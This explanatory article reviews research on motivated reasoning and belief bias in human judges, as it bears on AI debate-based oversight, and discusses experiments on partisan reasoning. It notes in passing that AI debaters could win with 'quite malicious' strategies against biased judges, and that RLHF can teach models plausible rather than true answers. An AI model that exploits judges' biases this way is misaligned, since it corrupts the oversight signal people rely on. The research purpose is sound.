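# Motivated reasoning by human judges in debate-based oversight of AI

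## What is debate-based oversight, and what is motivated reasoning?

Debate-based oversight is a proposed way for people to supervise AI systems on questions that people cannot answer unaided. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a human judge, who knows less than either of them, decides which is right. Developers can then reward the winning system in training. Debate is one of a family of methods, called scalable oversight, that are meant to let people supervise AI on tasks they could not check alone.

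Debate-based oversight depends heavily on the person who gives the verdict. People often accept weak arguments for what they already believe and look for flaws in good arguments against it. One explanation is motivated reasoning, in which wanting a conclusion to be true distorts how a person handles the evidence. If debate judges do this, they will sometimes choose a side because they wanted it to be right, and training will reward that side.

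### One debate, from question to reward

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018), using the example of a person asking where to go on vacation. One system answers Alaska and the other Bali. The judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer. The Alaska side objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, and the Bali side replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. If the Alaska side has no answer, Bali wins, even though nobody has listed every merit of the two places. A debate follows a single line of argument, and the hope is that two strong debaters, each trying to beat the other, will focus on the one that decides the question.

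In that original version, each system picks its own answer, and both may pick the same one. Experimenters usually assign one right answer and one wrong answer so that they can check whether the judge chose correctly. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) did this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, using language models as debaters. The questions were about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judge could not. In each of three rounds, the debaters simultaneously wrote up to 150 words each and could see the earlier rounds. A software tool marked quotations that matched the story exactly, so the judge could tell that they were genuine. The judge then read the transcript and chose an answer. In an interactive variant, the judge could also ask the debaters questions between rounds.

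The reward can be a plain win or something finer. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, used human debaters, most of them from New York University's debate team, and asked the judge for a probability on each answer after every round. The judge's final score was

S = log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the probability the judge placed on the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who stops at once on 50% scores −1. One who takes two more rounds and reaches 90% on the right answer scores about −0.25, while a judge who stops at once with only 10% on it scores about −3.3. The formula is a proper scoring rule, meaning that judges maximise their expected score by stating what they really believe. Each debater's score was log₂ of the probability that the judge gave to that debater's answer, true or false.

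Those scores went onto leaderboards and were not used to train any AI system. In a real application, they would be the training signal, so training would strengthen whatever habits of argument had persuaded the judge. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports an experiment like this, in which models learned by debating copies of themselves.

### Consultancy, the usual comparison

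In consultancy, the judge gets the same question and the same two answers as in a debate, but hears from only one AI system, the consultant, which argues for the answer it is randomly assigned. That answer is wrong half the time, and the judge does not know when. In Khan and colleagues' version, the consultant had 300 words a turn, so that the judge saw as much text as in a debate. The judge could ask probing questions and chose an answer after three rounds.

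Because the two protocols are otherwise so similar, a gap in accuracy between them is mostly due to the opponent. Consultancy also resembles the way developers already train chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs and the model learns to produce what they rate highly. If the raters cannot tell a true answer from a plausible one, the model learns to give plausible answers, whether or not they are true. Michael and colleagues describe consultancy as a worst-case variant of RLHF because it forces the model to defend a falsehood half the time, whereas an ordinary assistant may be right far more often. A protocol that beats consultancy may therefore still do no better than a mostly honest assistant.

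When humans did the arguing, judges in that experiment were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies. When GPT-4 argued instead, the gap disappeared. Khan and colleagues used newer models, selected their most persuasive arguments, and found a gap again. Their human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with no help. They also found that more persuasive debaters raised the accuracy of AI judges but more persuasive consultants lowered it.

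### A premise about lying, and the judge it assumes

The case for debate rests on Irving and colleagues' claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If this is true, a debater who lies will lose to an opponent who exposes the lie, and over many rounds of training honesty becomes the winning strategy. But the judge has to recognise the refutation, which is outside the debaters' control. Irving and colleagues therefore treat the claim as an empirical one that may hold in some settings and fail in others.

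Irving and colleagues' theoretical argument depends heavily on the judge. It replaces the human with a fast computer program H that returns "true" or "false". Alone, H can settle only easy questions. If one debater supplies evidence x, H can confirm any answer for which convincing evidence exists, written ∃x H(q, x) for a question q. If an opponent can reply with y, the condition becomes ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), meaning that some x must survive every possible reply. More rounds allow debate to settle harder questions, up to a very large class of problems known as PSPACE. But the proof can choose a suitable H, and H always applies its own rules correctly. A human judge may reject a sound step because it leads to an unwelcome conclusion, and Irving and colleagues call the whole comparison an analogy.

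"AI safety via debate" reports a small experiment in which the judge, an image classifier, had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels revealed by two debaters. With debate, the judge's accuracy was 88.9%, compared with 59.4% on random pixels. The lies that still succeeded clustered on two digits, 8 and 9; for instance, it was easy to pass off a 4 as a 9. This shows that errors can concentrate where a particular judge is easiest to fool. But the pattern probably arose because debaters could reveal only non-blank pixels, so it isn't evidence about human judges.

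The same paper discusses human judges in a section headed "Maybe humans believe whatever they want to hear?" It imagines a debater who opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes. The honest opponent's reply may fail because it depends on premises that both debaters accept but the judge does not. Irving and colleagues attribute the danger to belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by its conclusion. The heading describes a different problem from the example, since it is about what people want rather than what they already believe.

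### Believing, wanting and saying

Much of the modern research on motivated reasoning goes back to Kunda (1990), *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*. Kunda defined a motive as "any wish, desire, or preference that concerns the outcome of a given reasoning task" and distinguished two kinds. An accuracy motive is the wish to be right, whatever the answer is, and a directional motive is the wish to arrive at a particular answer. Both affect which memories and rules of inference a person uses. People with an accuracy motive use the ones that seem most appropriate, while people with a directional motive use the ones most likely to produce the conclusion they want. The term "motivated reasoning" now usually refers only to reasoning with a directional motive.

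Kunda argues that people who want to believe something still look for a justification that would persuade a neutral observer, and accept the unwelcome conclusion if they cannot find one. They do not notice that the wish has guided their search. Someone who hopes to do well at university, for example, remembers past successes more readily than failures, and feels that the evidence supports their hope.

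Kunda was not writing about AI, but this suggests a possible problem for debate. A judge who wants one answer to be true would normally have to build the case for it alone, whereas in a debate a skilled advocate supplies it. The opponent tries to take that case apart, and reasoning alone cannot settle which effect is stronger.

Several other things look like motivated reasoning from the outside, and one example can illustrate them all. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) mentions a coffee drinker who hears of a new study linking coffee to poor health.

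Suppose she has read reassuring reports for years and thinks coffee is very probably harmless. Her prior belief is how likely she finds that claim before she sees the new study. If the study changes her belief only a little, she has made no mistake, since one surprising result should not overturn a large body of evidence.

A person who thinks coffee is harmless shows confirmation bias when she searches for articles on its benefits, skips the others, and gives what she finds more weight than it deserves. A tea drinker with the same belief could do this too, because it doesn't require caring about coffee.

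Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument's logic by whether its conclusion seems true. Suppose a friend tells a coffee drinker that all harmless drinks lack a health warning, that coffee lacks a health warning, and that coffee is therefore harmless. The conclusion doesn't follow, because harmful drinks might lack a warning too, but she accepts the argument because the conclusion sounds right. She might have spotted the gap if the argument had been about cola, which she doubts is harmless.

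Motivated reasoning requires wanting a conclusion to be true. Suppose a woman who enjoys four cups of coffee a day reads a study that finds coffee harmful. She wants the study to be wrong, so she looks for faults in its method that she would have excused if it had found coffee harmless. The case is clearest if she already suspects that coffee is bad for her but hopes it isn't. If she then dismisses the study, her prior belief can't be the reason, because the study supports it.

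She might also tell her doctor that coffee does no harm while privately doubting it. She would then be misreporting her belief rather than reasoning badly. An experimenter who records only her answer cannot tell which has happened.

Experiments observe belief-congruent error, in which people accept a bad argument for what they already believe or reject a good one against it. The term is useful because it doesn't specify a cause, and the cause is hard to identify when what people want to be true is usually also what they think is true. Critics in the 1970s objected that prior beliefs could explain every supposed demonstration of motivated reasoning, and Hutmacher and colleagues describe that objection as still under debate.

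According to the same review, wanting a particular conclusion can affect how people recall information, what they choose to read, and how they evaluate it. A judge given a finished transcript has little choice about what to read, so evaluation matters most. Judges who decide when to end the session have more choice. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, 33% of the mistakes came from judges who ended the session too soon, after a single round or just after changing their minds. Those judges had no stake in the answer, but a judge who did could stop when the preferred side was ahead.

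### How the two subjects met

The year after debate was proposed, Irving and Askell (2019) argued in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that machine-learning research could not settle whether people are good enough judges. They wrote that a biased judge who is willing to adjust once a debater reveals the bias could still give unbiased verdicts, but that one with too much confirmation bias might accept misleading evidence and refuse to hear why it misleads. The best strategy against such a judge could be "quite malicious". They suggested that debate would help judges above some threshold of ability and do harm below it, but they did not know which side people fall on. They called the threshold an intuition and said it might vary too much between questions to be of much use.

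They proposed starting experiments at once, with people playing the debaters because the language models of 2019 could not hold a debate. In one of their own informal attempts, two people who knew theoretical computer science debated a question in front of a layperson, who believed the liar after misunderstanding the question. The honest debater never noticed the misunderstanding and so never corrected it. The layperson's error came from a failure of communication rather than a wish or prior belief, which shows that judges can go wrong without motivated reasoning.

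Irving and Askell also listed what a good test would need, including that the experimenters know the true answer, the false answer is plausible, and the debaters know more than the judge. They listed tasks that target a known bias as optional. The experiments with science-fiction stories fit the main requirements well but don't target a known bias. Judges have no view on the plot of a story they haven't read, so in the data of Michael and colleagues, they began with 45% to 55% confidence in either answer in 91% of debates. The study's accuracy figures therefore come from judges with almost no prior belief and no obvious reason to prefer either answer.

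Biased judges have since become a more central concern in the field. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, runs a research programme called the Alignment Project, whose *Cognitive Science* agenda opens with the problem of "systematic human error". Many judges make a systematic error in the same direction, so averaging their judgements does not remove it. The agenda covers how to design training so that a model produces good outputs even when it is more expert than the human raters whose judgements its training depends on. It assumes that the quality of those outputs can be known, at least in theory. It lists idiosyncratic priors, limited attention, cognitive biases and moral blind spots among the possible sources of error, but does not name directional motives. It proposes testing debate as one remedy, along with pooling several raters' answers and giving more weight to confident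 ones, and credits Irving and Askell with the initial thinking.

*AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (May 2026), lists five bottlenecks in human supervision, which are "biased and context-sensitive judgement", contested values, limited attention, limited counterfactual reasoning, and the difficulty of verifying work that exceeds one's expertise. Irving is also a co-author of this paper, so the 2018, 2019 and 2026 statements of the worry are not fully independent. A workshop proposal by an overlapping group, *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, goes further and asserts that the distortions psychologists have catalogued already contaminate the feedback that trains commercial AI systems. It does not measure how much, and it concedes that researchers have rarely applied the psychological literature on them to judgements of open-ended text.

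Debate experiments have begun to use questions on which judges already have opinions, such as the claims about COVID-19 in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025). *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) examined whether debate can lead judges to the truth despite their prior beliefs. A person with a firm opinion about COVID-19 usually has both a prior belief and a preference, and either could cause a wrong verdict.

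## How can an experiment tell motivated reasoning from a reasonable use of prior beliefs?

A debate judge's verdict alone doesn't show that she was biased. If she starts out thinking that a claim is probably false and still thinks so at the end, she may have given every argument the weight it deserved, like the coffee drinker who barely changes her mind after one surprising study.

To find motivated reasoning, an experimenter has to separate the effect of a person's wishes from the effect of what she already believed.

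### Two judges with the same verdict

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a belief. It is simplest to write with odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A belief of 20% has odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. For a claim C and evidence E, the rule is

P(C | E) / P(not C | E) = [P(C) / P(not C)] × [P(E | C) / P(E | not C)].

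The left side is the odds that the claim is true after seeing the evidence, and the first bracket is the odds before seeing it. The second bracket is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Thaler (2022), in *The Fake News Effect*, added a term for motive. His equation concerns whether a news source is truthful, but the same form works for any claim:

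P(C | E) / P(not C | E) = [P(C) / P(not C)] × [P(E | C) / P(E | not C)] × exp(φ[m(C) − m(not C)]).

Here m(C) is how attractive the person finds believing the claim, given the evidence, and m(not C) is how attractive they find believing the opposite. Their susceptibility, φ, is how strongly such wishes affect their reasoning. The exponential function, exp, turns the result into a multiplier. If φ is zero, the multiplier is 1 and only Bayes' rule is left. Otherwise the person reasons as if they had extra evidence for what they want to believe.

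Suppose two judges, Ana and Ben, see evidence that favours a claim 3 to 1. Ana starts with a 20% probability that the claim is true and doesn't care about the answer. Her odds go from 0.25 to 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, a probability of 43%. Ben starts at 50%, or odds of 1, but he wants the claim to be false, and this motive divides his odds by 4. He ends at 1 × 3 × ¼ = 0.75, also 43%. Both judges conclude with the same confidence that the claim is probably false, though only Ben's verdict is motivated.

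Asking Ana and Ben for their beliefs beforehand helps. It shows that Ana moved up from 20% and Ben moved down from 50%, although the evidence favoured the claim. But this reveals motivated reasoning in Ben only if the experimenter knows that the evidence favours the claim 3 to 1, and nobody knows such a number for a real argument about immigration or vaccines. If Ben sincerely thought the argument was so poor that it counted slightly against the claim, he was right to move down.

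The difference matters more as evidence accumulates. After three equally strong and independent pieces of evidence, Ana reaches 87%. If Ben's motive acts on each piece as it arrives, he falls to 30%. Debate is supposed to correct judges by giving them more arguments, which would help Ana but make Ben's judgment worse.

### A message that carries no information

Distrusting a source can also be reasonable. Suppose a woman is 80% sure that violent crime fell. A source that is equally likely to be always right or always wrong reports that it rose. The report is true only if she is mistaken, so she should put the chance that the source is truthful at 20%. If the source had reported that crime fell, she should have put that chance at 80%. An observer would see her trusting news she agrees with and distrusting news she doesn't, even though she has no motive to prefer either conclusion.

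Thaler designed an experiment in which this can't happen. One question gives the American murder and manslaughter rate in 2008, before Barack Obama became president, and asks for the rate in 2016. Participants give their median guess, the number that they think the true answer is equally likely to be above or below. They then see a message saying either that the answer is greater than their guess or that it is less. A computer picks the source of the message at random from "True News", which is always right, and "Fake News", which is always wrong. Participants don't know which source they have, and they state the probability that it is True News.

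An unbiased person learns nothing about the source from this message. She has just said that the answer is equally likely to be above or below her guess, so she expects True News and Fake News each to send "greater" half the time. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and her opinion of the source should not change. Someone who leans too heavily on prior beliefs in general, or who responds too weakly to evidence, would also give both messages the same rating. But a Republican who would like to learn that murders rose under Obama may trust "greater" more than "less".

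Thaler ran the experiment in June 2018 on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks. He analysed the answers of 987 Americans who passed attention checks, 897 of whom preferred one party to the other. They answered questions on nine political topics, on their own performance, and on neutral matters such as the latitude of the centre of the United States. Each received $3 and a chance of a $10 bonus, and that chance rose with the accuracy of their guesses and source ratings. The ratings were scored with a proper scoring rule, so participants had the best chance of the bonus if they rated sources honestly.

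Participants rated messages that favoured their party as 9 percentage points more likely to be true than messages that favoured the other party (standard error 0.6). Ratings on neutral topics fell in between. The gap was wider among stronger partisans and appeared on eight of the nine political topics. Participants averaged about 66 points per rating, less than the 75 they would have earned by answering 50% every time.

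When Thaler repeated the experiment a year later, the gap was 7.1 points on the political questions he reused word for word and 3.5 points on the others. The bias is therefore fairly small, and its size depends on the question.

### Could something other than motive explain the gap?

Some participants may have guessed in their party's favour without believing their answers. To check this, Thaler asked half of them for a second guess after the message. This group followed messages that favoured their party more often than messages that didn't. He argues that someone who only wanted to make a political statement would have done so with the first guess and had no reason to move further. This is plausible, but someone who enjoys making political statements could make another. The evidence for the shift was also weaker in the repeat experiment (p = 0.055).

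The first guesses may also not have accurately reported what people believed. If people guessed hastily, and more thought then moved them towards their party's position, they would trust friendly messages without any motive to do so. Thaler found that participants spent almost the same time on friendly and unfriendly messages (14.6 and 14.8 seconds). This suggests that friendly messages didn't make them think harder, but it doesn't rule out hasty first guesses.

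Payment can also distort answers. Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, gives the example of a woman who thinks her paralysed husband has a 10% chance of recovering. Money would be worth more to her if he recovered, because they could spend it together, so she would bet on his recovery as if she thought it more likely than she does. Tsakas warns that measurements of motivated beliefs can contain the same error. It could produce all of Thaler's 9-point gap only if participants valued the bonus about a fifth more when the answer favoured their party, which seems unlikely for a question about past murder rates. Such a difference is more plausible for a judge whose job or investments depend on the answer.

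Wanting something to be true does not always bias people towards believing it. *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning* (Thaler, 2022) used the same method on subjects such as infant mortality and the survival of children with leukaemia, where almost everyone hopes for the same answer. Across two experiments with over 1,500 participants, people rated good news as 0.2 points less likely to be true than bad news, with a standard error of 0.7. In one of those experiments, messages that favoured a participant's party had a 5.3-point advantage, and messages that the participant had done better than expected had an 8.5-point advantage.

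So a judge who would be happier if an answer were true may not be biased towards it. Bias is a greater risk when the answer relates to the judge's politics or self-image. Judges who state a probability after every round, as Michael and colleagues' judges did, might come to want their earlier estimates to have been right. This motive would resemble the wish to have performed well, but these experiments didn't test it.

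### The same fact, real or hypothetical

In *Are Preconceptions Postconceptions?*, Lilley and Wheaton (2024) found a way to test for motivated reasoning using informative facts. They asked people how much a fact would change their views and compared the answers with how much their views actually changed.

The researchers recruited 2,000 Americans through Prolific, an online survey company, and asked each of them about five of nine political issues. On taxation, for example, participants first guessed what share of income tax the top 1% of earners pay. One group then said whether taxes on the top 1% should rise. A second group learned the true figure before answering. A third group considered three possible figures, one at a time, and said what their view would be if each were true. The researchers didn't tell this group that one of the three figures was the true one.

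People who considered the true figure as a hypothetical said their views would differ clearly from the first group's. People who learned it as a fact gave views that were statistically indistinguishable from the first group's. They failed to change their minds mainly when the fact was unwelcome. For Democrats, one unwelcome fact was that 26.4% of the people American police shot and killed between 2015 and 2020 were black, a share they had greatly overestimated.

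This design doesn't require the researchers to decide how much a fact ought to matter, because participants decide that. Strong prior beliefs can't easily explain the result either, since the versions were assigned at random, so the groups should have started with similar beliefs.

People might accept a figure for the sake of argument but doubt it when a researcher presents it as true. Lilley and Wheaton tried to avoid this by asking what a named source reports, such as the number of record-hot years according to NASA. It is harder to rule out that people overstate their open-mindedness, since Lilley and Wheaton suggest that people like to appear open-minded. If they do overstate it, the mistake may be in their hypothetical answers, where they overestimate how much a fact would change their views. A tax statistic may be a poor reason to change one's view of what taxes should be, and people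 who ignored it may have reasoned well. The larger gap for unwelcome facts suggests motivated reasoning, but people may also be most eager to seem fair about those facts.

The third group later learned the true figure and gave their views again. They mostly kept to the answers they had given hypothetically, but the gap on a closely related question was as large as ever. A week later, much of the gap had returned on the original question too.

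### Learning which side to want

Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio for each piece of information, and the order of multiplication does not change the result. Two people with the same prior belief who see the same information in a different order should therefore end with the same belief. But a motive cannot affect how people read evidence until they have that motive, so it should matter more if it comes before the evidence, unless they go back and reconsider what they have read.

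Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, varied the order of information to test for motivated reasoning in people who only evaluate a policy. They asked 1,500 American Democrats and Republicans about six real ballot propositions that had supporters and opponents in both parties, including a plan to introduce ranked-choice voting in Colorado. Each participant saw a short argument for or against the proposition and a list showing one party's politicians in favour and the other's against, in random order. If party loyalty distorts how people read arguments, the list should have more influence when it comes before the argument.

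Participants were about 12 points more likely to say they would vote for the proposition when their own party, rather than the other one, supported it. Seeing the list first changed this gap by an estimated −0.8 points, and the data rule out an increase of much more than 1 point. Participants also showed no clear tendency to remember arguments better when they suited their party's position.

The same people rated arguments about 10 points more persuasive when the arguments agreed with their prior beliefs. Researchers have often taken that pattern as a sign of motivated reasoning, but such ratings alone can't identify a motive, because a person who trusts their own earlier judgement would show the same pattern.

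Little and Nunnari then ran a second experiment with another 1,500 people, using some of the same propositions but no information about parties. They assigned each person to write for or against a proposition and offered a bonus for persuasive writing. Some participants learned their side before reading four pieces of information, and others learned it afterwards.

This time it mattered whether people learned their side before or after reading. Among people who learned it after reading, those who argued for the proposition ended up 7.1 points more likely to support it than those who argued against. Among people who learned it before reading, the difference was about 12 points. The extra 4.7 points are the evidence of motivated reasoning, since everyone had the same kinds of information and the same task by the end. About half of the extra difference emerged while people were still reading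 and had written nothing, although Little and Nunnari hadn't planned that analysis.

This seems to be good news for debate, since the AI systems argue and the judge only evaluates. But Little and Nunnari had to choose propositions on which neither party had a known position, so that they could present each party as either for or against. Debates about COVID-19 or immigration are different because the parties' positions are already known. Little and Nunnari's test also detects only motives that the experiment creates. A judge who has cared about abortion for twenty years already wants one side to be right, so no ordering can show them the evidence before they have the motive.

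Thaler's participants were also evaluators, and they showed a clear bias on political topics. The results may differ because a party label isn't enough to create a motive on an unfamiliar question, while people already have their own motives on political questions. The tasks also differed, since Little and Nunnari gave people arguments to reason about and Thaler's messages contained none. No experiment here varies only one of these factors, so the explanation remains a guess.

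A judge may also have to argue, by writing a justification or defending a verdict to other judges. If that puts judges in the position of advocates, the second experiment may apply to them better than the first. But participants in the second experiment couldn't choose their side and were paid to persuade, so it doesn't show what happens when judges explain a verdict they reached themselves.

### The dispute over whether the bias is motivated

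The best-known sceptics are the psychologists Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand. They argue, in Lilley and Wheaton's summary, that information that conflicts with a person's politics usually conflicts with their prior beliefs too, and that it is rational to doubt surprising information when its source might be unreliable. Many experiments measure only whether people rate unwelcome information as less credible, so a perfectly rational person could appear to be engaging in motivated reasoning.

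Inattention is another possible explanation. Pennycook and Rand argue that people fall for partisan fake news mainly because they don't think enough about it. On this view, a judge who accepts a bad argument for a familiar conclusion may simply have failed to check the argument, whether or not she wanted the conclusion to be true.

Thaler replies that neither explanation fits his results. People could infer nothing from his messages, so their prior beliefs about the topic shouldn't have affected their trust in the source. Inattentive people would make mistakes but have no reason to favour their own party's messages. But he accepts that the sceptics may be right about situations where people have real information to weigh. Debate is such a situation, as was Little and Nunnari's first experiment, where the motive had no detectable effect.

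Thaler also suggests that the prior beliefs in the sceptics' argument may themselves come from motivated reasoning. His participants trusted false messages 6 points more than true ones on political topics, but not on neutral topics. A false message always tells people to move their guess further from the truth. Thaler thinks earlier motivated reasoning had already pushed participants' guesses away from the truth on political topics, so they welcomed a message that pushed them further the same way. If he is right, someone like Ana, who uses her 20% prior correctly today, may have got it by reasoning like Ben in the past. More evidence would still correct her, provided that she weighs it fairly.

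These experiments are evidence of a modest bias on some political questions, but the bias is hard to find elsewhere. They give much less support to the idea that people usually disagree because one side is reasoning in bad faith.

People can also differ widely in ways that an average doesn't show, as Qiao (2026) found in *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs*, using a laboratory experiment on rival explanations of the same evidence. A computer picked one of two carts, each containing an urn X and an urn Y with different mixtures of purple and orange balls. It then drew a ball from one of that cart's urns. Participants saw the ball but not the cart, and stated the probability that the ball came from urn X. A ball of the same colour could point to X if it came from one cart and to Y if it came from the other. In half of the tasks, participants received the same amount whichever urn the computer had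 picked. In the rest, they received more if it was X, which gave them a reason to want X without involving politics or self-image.

Qiao used the equal-pay tasks to sort participants by how they reasoned. More than 60% averaged over both carts. About 17% picked the cart that best explained the ball and ignored the other, though this share rose to about a third under different statistical assumptions. Wanting X raised the stated probability of X by 1.7 points overall, with an increase of 0.5 points among people who averaged and 8.4 points among people who picked one cart.

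Picking one explanation could be riskier than averaging over both, because a slight preference can change the answer more. Suppose one explanation implies a 75% chance of X, the other implies 25%, and they fit the evidence almost equally well. A slight preference for the first will move someone who averages a few points from about 50%, but it can move someone who picks from 25% to 75%. Qiao therefore expected the bias to be larger when the two explanations fitted about equally well. The estimates were in that direction but weren't statistically significant.

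A debate also asks the judge to choose between two explanations of the same evidence. If some judges settle on whichever explanation seems to fit better and forget the other, a slight wish for one side to be right could reverse their verdicts, even when the average judge shows almost no bias. However, Qiao's participants were judging coloured balls, and nobody was trying to persuade them.

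## Do people judge an argument by whether they agree with its conclusion?

A debate judge has to evaluate arguments, which is harder than reacting to a single fact or a coloured ball. But arguments are useful to experimenters because some are good or bad regardless of what anyone thinks of the conclusion, so a prior belief can't justify misjudging them.

The clearest cases come from logic, where an argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true, even if the premises are actually false. *(Ideo)Logical Reasoning* (Gampa, Wojcik and colleagues, 2019) gives this example: all things made of plants are healthy, cigarettes are made of plants, and therefore cigarettes are healthy. The argument is valid, but many people call it illogical. They object much less when "salads" replaces "cigarettes". People show this tendency, called belief bias, even when the topic isn't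 political.

### Political syllogisms

Almost everyone agrees about cigarettes. Political conclusions divide people, so belief bias should push them in opposite directions.

A woman who wants marijuana to be legal and thinks well of immigration might read that all dangerous drugs should be illegal and marijuana is a dangerous drug, so marijuana should be illegal. This argument is valid, even if she rejects a premise. She might then read that all enrichments to the United States are "vefs" (a nonsense word) and all vefs are immigrants, so all immigrants are an enrichment to the United States. She may like this conclusion, but it doesn't follow from the premises, which allow for immigrants who don't enrich the country. The same reasoning would imply that all animals are poodles, because all poodles are dogs and all dogs are animals.

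Gampa and colleagues gave 16 arguments like the one about marijuana to 924 visitors to a psychology website. They told people to assume the premises were true and to say only whether the conclusion followed. People were right 73% of the time. The more conservative they were, the more often they accepted arguments with conservative conclusions and rejected arguments with liberal ones. The odds ratio for this pattern was 1.49, where 1 would mean that politics made no difference. Validity mattered much more, since the odds of accepting an argument were about 8.6 times as high when it was valid.

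A further 1,489 people had a short training session in logic, with feedback, and then judged four political arguments in more natural language. In one, a judge thinks people may end the life of any living thing that isn't a person. She considers a fetus a person, so she concludes nobody may end its life. This is invalid because her rule covers only things that aren't persons. Even after the training, people were right just 53% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and they still showed the political bias. The bias was weaker in a nationally representative sample of 1,109 liberals and conservatives, where people's politics predicted how they rated conservative conclusions but not liberal ones. Gampa and colleagues call the effects modest.

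Keller, Hazelaar and colleagues (2023), in *Political ideology and environmentalism impair logical reasoning*, found the same pattern with arguments like the one about immigrants. They asked people about their politics several days before the logic task, so that the link between the two would be less obvious. Their American samples had 141, 192 and 439 people. The largest gave these results at the two ends of the political scale:

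| Argument | Very liberal people who accepted it | Very conservative people who accepted it |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, liberal conclusion | 87% | 74% |
| Valid, conservative conclusion | 74% | 91% |
| Invalid, liberal conclusion | 60% | 41% |
| Invalid, conservative conclusion | 48% | 60% |

These columns describe only 43 and 39 people, so the figures are rough, but the pattern was clear across the whole sample. A fourth study, of German students, found a similar bias among environmentalists. Keller and colleagues also cite Calvillo and colleagues (2020), who found that liberals and conservatives were each more likely to accept conclusions that matched their politics, and Aspernäs and colleagues (2023), who found much the same in a representative Swedish sample.

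A judge's beliefs could make her more lenient towards one side's arguments, good or bad, or worse at telling that side's good arguments from its bad ones. The table suggests mostly leniency. Very liberal people accepted valid arguments more often than invalid ones by 27 points when the conclusion was liberal and by 26 points when it was conservative. For very conservative people, the differences were 33 and 31 points. Gampa and colleagues also found that politics affected acceptance about equally for valid and invalid arguments.

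This is fairly good news for debate. Even at the political extremes, people accepted a valid argument for the other side more often (74%) than an invalid one for their own (60%). Their suspicion was sometimes useful, because they were better at spotting the other side's bad arguments than their own side's. But a debater can rarely win by logic alone, and most real arguments offer evidence that makes a conclusion more likely, so they aren't valid in the strict sense.

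### Everyday arguments

In *For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality* (2026), Calvin Deans-Browne and Henrik Singmann asked participants to rate political claims, such as "Abortions should be legal in the US", on a seven-point scale from "extremely false" to "extremely true". Participants also read a short argument about each claim and rated the argument's quality on a six-point scale.

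The researchers varied the quality of arguments by changing how well the evidence supported the claim. A good argument for gun control might be that the American gun homicide rate is 25 times the average of 22 other rich countries. Bad arguments reworded the claim or appealed to tradition, popularity or a famous person's opinion. The researchers first asked 49 people to compare the good and bad versions side by side, to check that the difference was noticeable.

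Hedrih (2025), in *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions*, reports that people in a first experiment rated good arguments higher, but their beliefs affected the ratings roughly three times as much as argument quality did. Stating their beliefs first might have led people to think they should use them, so half of the participants in a second experiment rated the arguments before stating their beliefs. The results were the same.

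The third experiment included arguments that contradicted themselves. Each gave evidence for its conclusion, then against it, then more evidence for it. The left-leaning and right-leaning versions used essentially the same sentences in a different order but ended with opposite conclusions. People on the left and people on the right both gave higher ratings to the version that matched their politics.

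*Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority* (Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues, 2024) reports a related experiment in which 152 Americans rated arguments of exactly 75 words. People rated good arguments 0.79 points above self-contradictory ones and 1.45 points above appeals to authority, such as a defense of legal abortion that relied mainly on President Biden's support for it. Ratings differed more between the two ends of the belief scale, by about 1.95 points.

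Those averages imply that people with the strongest beliefs would rate an appeal to authority for their own side about half a point above a good argument for the other side (1.95 − 1.45 = 0.5). People with milder beliefs would rate the good argument higher. For those one step from the middle of the scale, the gap would be wide, because they would favour their own side by only about 0.65 points. A judge's belief may therefore do little harm until it is very strong, at least when one argument is clearly better.

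The three-to-one ratio between the effects of belief and quality can't be assumed to hold generally, because it depends on how bad the researchers chose to make the bad arguments. In Deans-Browne and colleagues' figures, the effect of belief is only about a third larger than that of the largest difference in quality. FORRT, which keeps an online record of replications, counts their experiment as a successful replication, but both of the original researchers took part in it.

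As with syllogisms, belief seems to raise or lower all the ratings more than it makes people worse at telling good arguments from bad ones. Deans-Browne and colleagues found that people rated good arguments above bad ones by about the same amount whether or not they agreed with the conclusions. Using a different statistical method, Deans-Browne and Singmann (2023), in *Investigating the belief bias in everyday political reasoning*, found that people with stronger beliefs were better at telling the two apart, but they caution that the choice of method may explain the difference in results.

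Relying on a prior belief can also be less of a mistake when rating these arguments than in logic. A 75-word argument leaves a lot out, and a reader who knows the subject may know of other evidence that supports it. Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues (2025) point out in *Differential Memory for Belief-Congruent versus Belief-Incongruent Arguments Cannot Explain Belief-Driven Argument Evaluation* that a reasonable person's rating may depend on both the prior belief and the argument.

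They also tested one explanation for this effect. An argument that people agree with might remind them of related things they already know, which then seem to be part of the argument. If so, people should later "remember" supporting points that weren't in it. The researchers gave 112 people a surprise memory test after they rated the arguments. Belief again had a larger effect on ratings than quality did (1.2 points versus 0.68), but it didn't affect memory consistently enough to explain the ratings.

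### Reading a table of numbers

A debater may also show the judge a table of data. As with a syllogism, there is a right answer about what the table shows, whatever the reader thinks about the subject.

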